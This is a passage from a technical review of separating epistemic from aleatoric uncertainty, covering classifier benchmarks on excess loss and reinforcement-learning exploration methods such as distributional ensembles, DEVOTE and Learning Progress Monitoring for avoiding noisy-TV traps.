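| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.999 |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.946 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.923 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.772 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.805 |
| NatPN | 1.858 | 0.526 | −0.625 |

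SWAG fits a bell curve to weights collected late in training. DDU bases its epistemic estimate on how unusual an image's features are. NatPN predicts a Dirichlet distribution, as evidential networks do.

Most of the epistemic estimates contain information about excess loss, but so do the aleatoric ones. For 13 of the 14 methods, the aleatoric estimate identified excess loss better than the epistemic estimate did, although often by very little. The evidential network came first at identifying excess loss, but its two estimates ranked the photographs in almost exactly the same order, so they were effectively a single estimate. It also had the highest excess loss of any method across the whole test.

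The deep ensemble was the most accurate classifier and the best at detecting photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, but it came eighth at ordering excess loss. Across all 14 methods, the ranking by excess loss had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by detection of these similar images, and 0.04 with the ranking by detection of very different ones, such as digits and textures. Chance variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because the excess-loss rankings from different training seeds had a correlation of 0.93.

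Paplhám and colleagues explain the mismatch by working out the ideal score for each task. For out-of-distribution detection, it is how common an input is among the unfamiliar images divided by how common it is among the familiar ones, which doesn't depend on the labels. A network may predict the right probabilities for an unfamiliar image, and so have no excess loss, while making a bad mistake on a familiar one. Studies of epistemic collapse often report how well an estimate detects unfamiliar images, but this is weak evidence about whether the estimate measures excess loss. The choice of loss also matters. Under squared-error and zero-one losses, the correlations with out-of-distribution detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53.

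### When total loss and excess loss come apart

The ranking by excess loss agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96, with the ranking by selective prediction, in which a classifier declines inputs to keep its total loss low. Yet limiting excess loss and limiting total loss can call for opposite choices. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of a photograph that people label "cat" and "dog" equally often, and the network predicts 50-50. The expected loss is 0.69 nats, but none of it is excess. Everyone labels another photograph "cat", but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 55%, so the loss is 0.60 nats, all of it excess. A classifier should decline the ambiguous photograph first if it is trying to limit total loss, but the photograph everyone labels "cat" if it is trying to limit excess loss.

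Such conflicts were rare on CIFAR-10H, where total loss and excess loss ranked the photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. A method could therefore do well on both tasks without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. But when the networks trained on the full proportions of people's labels for Treeversity#6, a set of plant images, only 23% of the total loss was excess, and the correlation between the method rankings for the two tasks dropped to 0.25.

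Having two estimates should help a classifier that must limit both total and excess loss. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule for such a classifier is to decline inputs according to a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, with weights that depend on how strict each limit is. They measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable trade-offs, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is declining inputs in random order. On Treeversity#6, the median shortfall with the best weighted sums of a method's two estimates was 0.28, only 9% smaller than with its best single estimate. On Pig, another dataset where the losses differed, it was 0.40, only 4% smaller. The reductions were this small even though the researchers chose the weights on the test images, which favours the methods.

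The benchmark compares estimates with excess loss, which includes errors caused by an unsuitable network or imperfect training, as well as those caused by too little data. An estimate that captured only the lack of data, which is all some methods are designed to measure, would therefore score worse. Lack of data did cause much of the excess loss, though. For networks trained on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs, average excess loss fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

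### Are the two estimates entangled?

If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates always rise and fall together, a user can't tell from them whether an input is noisy or unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* calculated the rank correlation between the two parts of the entropy identity for twelve methods. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the identity fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

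Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true values may also be correlated, because networks often make their worst errors on images that people find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between true aleatoric uncertainty and excess loss was 0.87. Perfect estimates would show the same correlation, so a correlation of 0.93 between estimates is only slightly suspicious.

That defence doesn't extend far beyond CIFAR-10H. On the eight other image-classification datasets tested, the true correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 for networks trained on one label per image, and it was mostly lower for networks trained on the full proportions. Even on CIFAR-10H, the correlation was only 0.22 under zero-one loss.

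*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* anticipated the objection for ImageNet. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are rarer in that dataset, but the paper put it at no more than 0.45. That figure is less reliable than it seems, because it comes from comparing people's disagreement with the networks' own epistemic estimates, whose accuracy is in dispute.

The paper also found that an ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This proves that high correlations are avoidable on ImageNet, but not that both estimates are right, since a random number would also have a low correlation with the classifier's uncertainty. The Mahalanobis score detected corrupted images better than any other method, but it had been trained on corruptions of the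 same severity, and its advantage disappeared when the severity changed. Low correlation was no sign of quality in the results from Paplhám and colleagues either. NatPN had by far the lowest correlation, and its epistemic estimate was much worse than a random order.

Comparing each estimate with both true values would be more informative. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes two requirements from another paper of the same year. Each estimate should follow its own true value, and it should not respond when only the other true value changes. The way a network is trained can greatly affect how well its estimates meet these requirements. In one comparison, the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.312 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for a pretrained one. If the two true values change together, researchers have to vary one while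 holding the other fixed, which is rarely possible with natural images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors, so that researchers can calculate both true values.

Some of the entanglement may arise because the standard formulas compute both estimates from the same predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains a separate part of the network for each estimate, one to predict errors that further learning could remove and the other to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate followed the ambiguity recorded in the data, such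 as disagreement between annotators, while the epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and to how much data was available. But training the aleatoric part requires a record of that ambiguity, which a dataset with one label per input doesn't contain.

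## How is the split made for an agent whose actions bring rewards?

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its own actions rather than from examples labelled with the right answer. At each step, it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. The value of an action in a given state, often written Q, is the average return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

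### A random return and an unknown average

Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability and then the episode ends. The variance of the return is 25, however often the agent tries the action. The agent's uncertainty about the average return shrinks with more tries, from a variance of about 2.5 after ten to 0.025 after a thousand. The spread of the return is aleatoric uncertainty, and the uncertainty about its average, which is the action's value, is epistemic. The distinction matters because a cautious agent may avoid actions whose returns vary widely, whereas an agent that is trying to learn should choose actions whose average return is still uncertain.

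*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random transitions between states and randomness in the agent's policy. The policy's randomness is aleatoric only while the policy stays fixed, since the agent could remove it by acting predictably.

An agent can also learn a model of its environment. In *EUBRL* (2025), the agent keeps a belief over the possible transition probabilities and rewards. It computes epistemic uncertainty from this belief with the same variance or mutual information formula used for an ordinary predictor, with the next state or reward as the outcome. But to choose between actions, an agent needs to know how uncertain their values are, and an action's value depends on everything that happens afterwards.

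### How ignorance of a distant reward affects the present

Imagine a corridor in which each state leads to the next and the agent knows every reward except one, k steps ahead. Its belief about that reward has variance v. The present value includes the unknown reward multiplied by γᵏ, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The unknown reward therefore adds

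**γ²ᵏ · v**

to the variance of the present value. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.81v for a reward one step ahead, 0.12v at ten steps and 0.00003v at fifty. With γ = 0.99, it is still 0.37v at fifty steps. If several rewards are unknown and the agent's beliefs about them are independent, their contributions add up.

The agent can compute its epistemic uncertainty about an action's value, measured by the posterior variance, one step at a time. In the Bellman equation, an action's value is its average reward plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the next state. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) derives a similar recursion for the posterior variance and proves that its solution is an upper bound on it. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a recursion that gives the variance exactly, under certain assumptions.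 The older recursion can overstate the variance by counting some aleatoric uncertainty about the next state's value as epistemic.

### Why the supervised recipe doesn't transfer

One approach is to train an ensemble to predict values and measure how much its members disagree. The agent isn't given the true value of an action, so it usually builds a training target by adding the reward it received to γ times its own estimate of the next state's value. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, emphasise that uncertainty about the current state's value must therefore include uncertainty about the target.

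If every member of an ensemble learns from the same target at the start of the corridor, their value estimates there will converge to the same number after enough visits, even though the reward at the far end is still unknown. If each member instead builds targets from its own estimates, differences in their estimates of the distant reward can pass back along the corridor, as the γ²ᵏ rule requires.

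The agent's policy also determines which data it sees. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the values it is trying to learn change too. States it never visits stay unknown. An agent that always turns left at a junction learns no more about the right-hand path than Young's learner does about input 1 from examples of input 0. The agent could reduce its ignorance by following a policy that sometimes turns right, but not by collecting more data under its current policy.

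### Two networks and a distribution of returns

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a practical way to estimate both parts. They start from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole distribution of the return instead of only its average. Their network outputs a set of quantiles, such as the amounts that the return falls below 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. They train two such networks so that each is approximately an independent sample from the posterior. If the networks' values for quantile i are aᵢ and bᵢ, the estimates are

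**epistemic = ½ × average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²**

**aleatoric = covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ across the quantiles**

The factor of one half is needed because the difference between two independent samples has twice the variance of one sample. The covariance measures the spread that both networks agree on. For example, suppose one network gives quantiles of 1, 4 and 7, and the other 3, 4 and 5. The epistemic estimate is 1.33 and the aleatoric estimate is 2. The variances of the two networks' quantiles are 6 and 0.67, which average 3.33. Using a single network's variance as the aleatoric estimate would therefore give a value 1.33 too high on average here, because it would count the networks' disagreement as noise.

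Clements and colleagues built an agent that uses these estimates to choose its actions. For each action, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the aleatoric standard deviation from the average return. It then draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the result, with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate, and takes the action with the highest draw. Acting on a random draw from one's beliefs is called Thompson sampling, and it makes the agent try actions with high epistemic uncertainty more often.

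The test environment was a small grid beside a cliff. The path along the ledge returned 4.8 on average, but at each step wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. A safer path always returned 4. Over 30 training runs, an agent without the risk penalty learned to take the ledge, while agents with the penalty learned to take the safe path. An agent that estimated aleatoric uncertainty from a single network's variance took longer to find the safe path and fell more often than one that used the covariance.

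On five simplified Atari games, a version of the agent without the risk penalty scored higher than three comparable agents. Even after 5 million steps, 10–20% of its actions were not the ones it rated best. Clements and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent explored at the right moments, since forcing a comparable agent to take more random actions made it perform worse. The continued exploration also means that the agent performed well without its epistemic estimate reaching zero.

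Both networks learn from the same targets, so the method has the problem described in the corridor example. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only "one-step" uncertainty about the target, and defend it as a way to identify actions that the agent has seldom tried. It may be good enough for that purpose, but it doesn't measure everything the agent doesn't know about the return.

Other agents combine the two estimates into a weighted sum. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, object that an agent that seeks a high sum will keep returning to risky actions, because the aleatoric part never falls. Their agent instead learns one return distribution that accounts for its uncertainty about its parameters, then chooses actions with a high mean and low variance. Averaged over ten runs, it earned more than three earlier methods on two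 Atari games and a driving simulator. But it also avoids variance, which is useful in a driving task that penalises unsafe behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining the uncertainties differently.

### Four requirements

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements for an agent's uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and should be higher in an environment very different from that one. An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty, and should earn more reward in new conditions.

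They added four methods to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Three were dropout, an ensemble and an evidential network. The fourth, deep kernel learning, uses a neural network to summarise the state and a Gaussian process to predict the value, and its predictions are more uncertain for unfamiliar states. They ran tests on three standard control tasks, with five runs of each: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft.

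| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster than aleatoric | Yes | Yes | No aleatoric estimate | Yes |
| Epistemic estimate is high in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling earns more in new conditions | Yes | Yes | No aleatoric estimate | Yes |

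Agents using the four methods learned at similar speeds when they explored by occasionally taking a random action. Only the evidential network's epistemic estimate fell. The other three estimates rose or did not settle, so an agent can improve while its measured epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall. Dropout and the ensemble still helped the agent explore, even though their estimates would have been useless for judging when to stop training.

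The evidential network's success should be interpreted cautiously because its confidence in a state depends on how densely similar states occur in the training data. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty can therefore fall as states become familiar, even if the agent hasn't learned their values accurately. Charpentier and colleagues say that this fall should reflect accumulated knowledge "and thus the convergence" of the agent, but they didn't compare the uncertainty estimate with the errors in the agent's value estimates.

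### Does the calculation settle on one answer?

Many Bayesian agents repeat two steps. They compute a belief about the values from the data and their current targets, then use that belief to make new targets. Until recently it was unclear whether this process would settle down. Van der Vaart and colleagues prove that it does for a broad class of methods. With a fixed dataset, each round brings any two starting beliefs closer together, so all of them end at the same final belief. For a fixed policy, the mean of this belief is the ordinary value estimate, and its covariance Σ satisfies

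**Σ = AΣAᵀ + S**

where S is the uncertainty added locally at each step and A contains γ times the probabilities of moving between states and actions. In the corridor, this reproduces the γ²ᵏ rule.

The formula can have a unique answer that is still wrong. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and gives the same reward each time, but the agent's belief about that reward has variance v. The state's value is the reward divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 its variance is 100v. The formula gives only about 5.3v because it treats the uncertainty at each step as independent, when the same unknown reward recurs at every step. This kind of convergence also doesn't show how much the agent has learned. The belief stops changing because the dataset is fixed, and it can still be very wide.

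The analysis also shows a bias in Thompson sampling. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, but the agent's sampled value for each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two samples averages 0.5, so a target that uses it is too high. If the agent chooses the action with one sample and estimates its value with another, the average is 0. In simulations by van der Vaart and colleagues, the overestimate grew in proportion to the local uncertainty, and using two independent samples removed it.

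They also used epistemic uncertainty to control how much an agent changes its policy in one update. Proximal policy optimisation, a common training method, limits the size of these changes. Their version raised the limit to as much as double when value estimates were certain, and lowered it to as little as half when they were uncertain. Across 16 environments with 20 runs each, an ensemble version improved performance in several and caused no major loss in the others. A version with a Laplace approximation also helped in several, but did much worse on the game Breakout. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates are useful for controlling updates, although the experiments didn't test whether they are the right size.

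### Which experiences should an agent learn from again?

Many agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. Prioritised replay selects experiences for which the agent's value estimate was far from its target. A large gap may mean that the agent has something to learn, or merely that the reward was random. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare this with an exploring agent's attraction to unpredictable noise. They instead give each experience the priority

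**½ ln(1 + E/A)**

where E is an epistemic estimate and A is the aleatoric estimate from Clements and colleagues' method. The formula comes from estimating an unknown average with a bell-curve prior of variance E. It gives the reduction in entropy from one measurement with noise variance A. If E is 1, the priority is 0.35 when A is 1 but only 0.05 when A is 9, because a noisy measurement reveals less.

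Carrasco-Davis and colleagues compute E by adding the squared distance between the estimate and its target to the ensemble's disagreement. Without the added distance, an ensemble whose members all started out identical would show no epistemic uncertainty, however wrong they were. But each target contains noise. Even when an agent has learned the true average of a random reward, the squared distance from individual rewards to that average still averages out to the noise variance, so E doesn't fall to zero and can't measure what remains to be learned. Dividing E by A compensates for this when ranking experiences, since well-learned rewards then have similar priorities whatever their noise.

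In a test with five actions with the same average reward but different amounts of noise, ordinary prioritised replay chose the noisiest action too often. The new rule did about as well as one that used the true error in each estimate, which a real agent wouldn't know. On 57 Atari games, the new agent had a higher median score than agents using ordinary replay, including one with the same ensemble of ten value estimates. It also outperformed a version that used E alone. The main results averaged only three runs per game, but given the matched comparisons, the improvement probably came from the priority rule rather than the ensemble. Training took about 162 hours, compared with 149 for a similar agent without an ensemble.

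### Keeping unexplored regions uncertain

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways a network's uncertainty about values can fail. It may vanish in regions without data, become unstable as it passes back from later time steps to earlier ones, or stop influencing the agent because the network has lost its ability to adapt. The paper's algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses each problem separately.

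DEVOTE adds several fixed random functions to a trainable network, which learns to cancel them wherever the agent has data. Whatever remains uncancelled elsewhere is the uncertainty estimate. The choice of random functions matters because nearly straight ones are easy to cancel even in the gaps between data. On eight standard regression datasets, more variable functions raised DEVOTE's average score for detecting unfamiliar inputs to 0.844, compared with 0.734 for an ordinary ensemble (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of its errors, averaging 0.304 against 0.176 for DEVOTE.

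In ordinary value learning, the random functions also enter the training targets, where they act like random rewards. DEVOTE avoids this by using separate networks to learn the value, cancel the random functions and pass the remaining uncertainty back through time. An action then has high epistemic uncertainty if the agent has little data on it or if it leads towards unfamiliar states, though more distant states count for less. For exploration, DEVOTE sums the absolute size of this remaining signal. This encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar states, but the sum is no longer a posterior variance.

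Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE in five environments with five runs each. Three of the environments had no rewards. DEVOTE visited more of the available states than four other methods in two of these, a spiral maze and a simulated running task, and matched the best of them in the third, a grid. In the other two environments, a simulated ant had to walk around a wall and a robot arm had to move a cube, and the obvious way to earn reward led away from the solution. DEVOTE earned the highest return in both after 40 million steps. These results are good evidence that the signal helps exploration, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee that its size is correct.

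### Has the agent converged, or just stopped exploring?

A fall in an agent's estimated epistemic uncertainty about value doesn't by itself show that the agent has found the best policy. Suppose the left of two doors always pays 1, and the agent's belief about the right door's average payment is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent always chooses the door with the higher expected payment, it will go left every time. Its uncertainty about the left door will fall to zero, but its uncertainty about the right door won't change, and it will still believe there is a 31% chance that the right door is better. If someone monitors uncertainty only for the actions the agent takes, its epistemic uncertainty will seem to have disappeared.

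The agent has converged only in the sense that it knows the value of its current policy. To learn whether another policy would be better, it needs to consider actions it doesn't take and states it doesn't visit. Low estimated epistemic uncertainty for every available action would be stronger evidence of convergence, provided the method passes uncertainty back from later states correctly. Discounting can still hide a lot of uncertainty about distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, an unknown reward fifty steps away has almost no effect on the present estimate, whereas with the value of 0.998 that Diaz-Bone and colleagues used, 82% of its variance remains.

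Their U-shaped maze experiment shows that exploration can stop too early. Two agents began by exploring the same region. One had part of its exploration networks periodically reset towards random weights so that the networks could keep adapting, and by 500,000 steps it had entered the other corridor. The agent without resets stayed in the region it already knew, although much of the maze was still unvisited. These were individual runs, but stronger resets also increased average coverage across five runs.

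Someone with a simulator can check an agent's value estimates by placing it in states it rarely visits. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did this for a fixed policy that swings up and balances a pole. From each chosen state, they ran the policy 16 times and compared the average return with the agent's value estimate. With DEVOTE's learning method, uncertainty was low in commonly visited states and remained higher in rare ones, where some value estimates were still badly wrong. Ordinary value learning gave similar uncertainty almost everywhere, so its uncertainty didn't distinguish states the agent had learned about from states it had never seen.

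## How does an exploring agent avoid wasting time on noise?

Besides stopping too soon, an agent can keep exploring something it will never learn to predict. This failure often affects agents rewarded for curiosity. When an environment gives few rewards, designers can add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own experience. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error as this reward. The agent trains a dynamics model to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and its reward grows with the prediction error. Unfamiliar places tend to produce large errors, so the agent goes there, and the reward shrinks as the model learns.

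In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested such agents in 54 games and simulations with no other reward. One version scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

The method fails when the environment contains a source of noise. In the noisy-TV problem, a television shows a random picture whenever the agent changes the channel. Even the best possible prediction will usually be wrong, so the reward never fades and the agent has no reason to leave. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Without the television, agents that lacked curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television made learning much slower, although some agents eventually learned the route.

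Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for a Bayesian learner the expected log loss equals the expected information gain about the environment plus the aleatoric entropy. This is the entropy identity again, and an agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for both parts. As the agent learns, the information gain goes to zero but the aleatoric entropy remains, so noise keeps earning reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe an agent that must choose between a test that reveals an unknown fact about its environment and a display of random digits and colours. The policy that earns the most reward for surprise always chooses the display, even though the agent already knows the display's exact probabilities.

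Noisy televisions also occur in environments where no one has added them. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports one in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places each time the player's car leaves the maze and returns. A curious agent learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable times.

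### Rewarding disagreement

One remedy is to reward the agent only for epistemic uncertainty. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several dynamics models and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. Suppose the television shows either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict 0.5. Once every model does so, the reward is zero, although each prediction is still wrong by 0.5. In a corridor the agent has never entered, the models make different guesses, so the agent is rewarded for going there. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of reward to train driving agents before they are given a task.

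Rewarding disagreement between models works only once their predictions about the television converge. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that it kept agents from getting stuck on noise in small grid mazes, but not in Super Mario Bros. or Space Invaders when an extra action replaced the screen with a random photograph. They suggest that the method fails when the noise source produces many new images. The predictions probably keep differing because each photograph is also the input for the next prediction, and the models have not been trained on it.

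Disagreement can also vanish too early. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured disagreement in an ensemble that predicted values and found a variance of about 10⁻⁷, too small to guide exploration. They instead used a reward based on visit counts, with a penalty for noise. The count-based part falls with every visit, even if the model has learned nothing, so a low value doesn't show that learning is complete.

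### Subtracting the noise

Another approach keeps the prediction error but subtracts an estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to predict both the next observation and its variance, as Kendall and Gal did for images. The reward is

**squared error − η × predicted variance**

where η sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. If the television's squared error averages 1.0 and the network predicts a variance of 1.0, the average reward is zero. A corridor with an error of 0.8 and a predicted variance of 0.1 pays 0.7.

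Because the variance output also picks up the network's own errors, the reward disappears too early if that output adjusts to the corridor before the network has learned to predict it. If it adjusts slowly to the television, the agent stays there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues add a setting, λ, to the usual training loss for such a network:

**squared error/v + λ ln v**

where v is the predicted variance. This loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ, so λ = 1 gives the ordinary noise estimate and λ = 0.1 gives one ten times larger. In a grid maze with a noisy television, agents found 92 new states with λ = 0.1 but only 5 with λ = 1. Without the television, they found 100 and 85. The method therefore needed a large overestimate of the noise to work in this maze, with negative rewards raised to zero. In Super Mario Bros. it was less sensitive to the settings, and it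 did much better than disagreement when a noisy television was present. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the subtraction removes exactly the aleatoric part.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a separate network, the critic, to estimate the error that the dynamics model will still have after learning. Each time the dynamics model trains on an observation, the critic learns to predict the model's new error on it. The agent's reward is the model's error before training minus the critic's prediction. They tested this on a grid in which half the cells always showed the same pattern and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the dynamics model's average error on the learnable half over five runs.

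| Reward | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Error minus critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise | 1.74 |

The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the dynamics model had learned to predict the other half. It was easier to estimate how hard a pattern was to predict than to learn the pattern itself. Random actions did well partly because the grid had no walls, so the agent often moved into the learnable half by chance.

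### Rewarding progress

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error. Expected error is the aleatoric floor plus the excess loss. If the floor stays the same, subtracting a later error from an earlier one cancels it and leaves only the change in excess loss, so the agent doesn't need to estimate how much of its error is noise.

The one-step version in the table above worked badly because it measures progress on the same observation that the model just trained on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the black-and-white television, then sees white and moves its prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. Its error on that picture falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05. If the next picture is black, the prediction moves to 0.495 and the agent gets 0.055. The agent can keep getting these rewards forever without the model improving.

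This measure of progress overstates how much even a perfect Bayesian learner learns. After one flip, the newcomer to the coin raises the probability of the side that came up from 1/2 to 2/3, which reduces the log loss on that flip by 0.288 nats. But the expected information gain about the coin's bias was only 0.193 nats. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average, this measure is never less than the information gain when each outcome depends only on the agent's action and a fixed unknown rule. For a Bayesian learner, both quantities go to zero as data accumulate, so the overstatement disappears too.

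One proposal is to measure how much an observation improves the predictions of later observations. Under the same conditions, this improvement is on average no more than the information gain, and it approaches the information gain as the number of later observations grows. In one experiment, an agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the noise varied across the input range in a checkerboard pattern. An agent rewarded for surprise learned less about the function than one that chose at random. Agents rewarded for either measure of progress did about as well as one trained directly to improve the final predictions.

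This second kind of progress can also be misleading when each state depends on the one before. For example, suppose a television picks a random channel and stays on it for two steps. An agent that sees the channel can better predict the next picture, but it learns nothing about how the television works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment.

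### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which tests the dynamics model on new observations before training on them. It compares each new error with the error that the previous version of the model would have been expected to make. LPM works as follows:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error, together with the current observation and action, in a short queue of recent experiences.
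2. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on all the stored experiences. A second network, the error model, trains on the queue and learns how large the dynamics model's log error was before this update.
3. For each new observation, the intrinsic reward is

**log error predicted by the error model − log error of the current dynamics model**

The reward is zero until the queue is full. The agent adds it, multiplied by a chosen weight, to any reward from the environment.

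Suppose the error on the television is always 1.0. The error model's prediction and the current log error are both log 1.0, so the reward is zero. In a corridor, an update reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.4, so the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. An agent rewarded for prediction error would still choose the television, because 1.0 is more than 0.4. The table continues the example for a corridor whose own noise keeps the error from falling below 0.2.

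| Update | Television error | Television reward | Corridor error | Corridor reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

By the fourth update, the reward for the corridor is almost zero, although the error remains. Learning progress can therefore signal saturation without explicitly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The agent only has to detect that the error has stopped falling, without identifying 0.2 as the corridor's noise level. On a real television, errors would vary from picture to picture, so the rewards would average about zero instead of being exactly zero.

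Hou and colleagues first tested LPM on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM gave similar rewards for both kinds of pair from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. With the noise-subtraction method from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for the random pairs for part of that time. EDT, which rewards observations unlike those the agent has already seen, gave higher rewards for the random pairs throughout.

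They then compared exploration in a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, over ten runs. The maze had either no noise, a wall showing random pixels, or a random photograph that replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. LPM reached 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in each case. Without noise, EDT reached 1,276 states and LPM about 1,269. Across the three conditions, LPM averaged 1,348 states, 95 more than the next-best method. LPM did better with noise than without it, which suggests differences of this size may partly reflect chance.

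A simpler test, in which the agent had to explore a valley by moving a car, compared the method with six others. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random readings. Random network distillation (RND) rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. IDF rewards prediction error on features chosen to reflect what the agent can control. EME, like EDT, rewards unfamiliar observations. The table shows the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

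| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| IDF | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points between runs.

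LPM was tested on three Atari games, each with and without random photographs, and had the highest score in four of the six comparisons. Adding the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score on Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added. These results are good evidence that LPM resists noise, but weaker evidence that rewarding progress is better in general than subtracting noise, because each method did best in the tests run by its own developers and noise subtraction depends heavily on its settings.

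### Does progress measure information gain?

Hou and colleagues call the LPM reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning how far the data move the posterior over the model's parameters away from the prior. What they prove is a lower bound:
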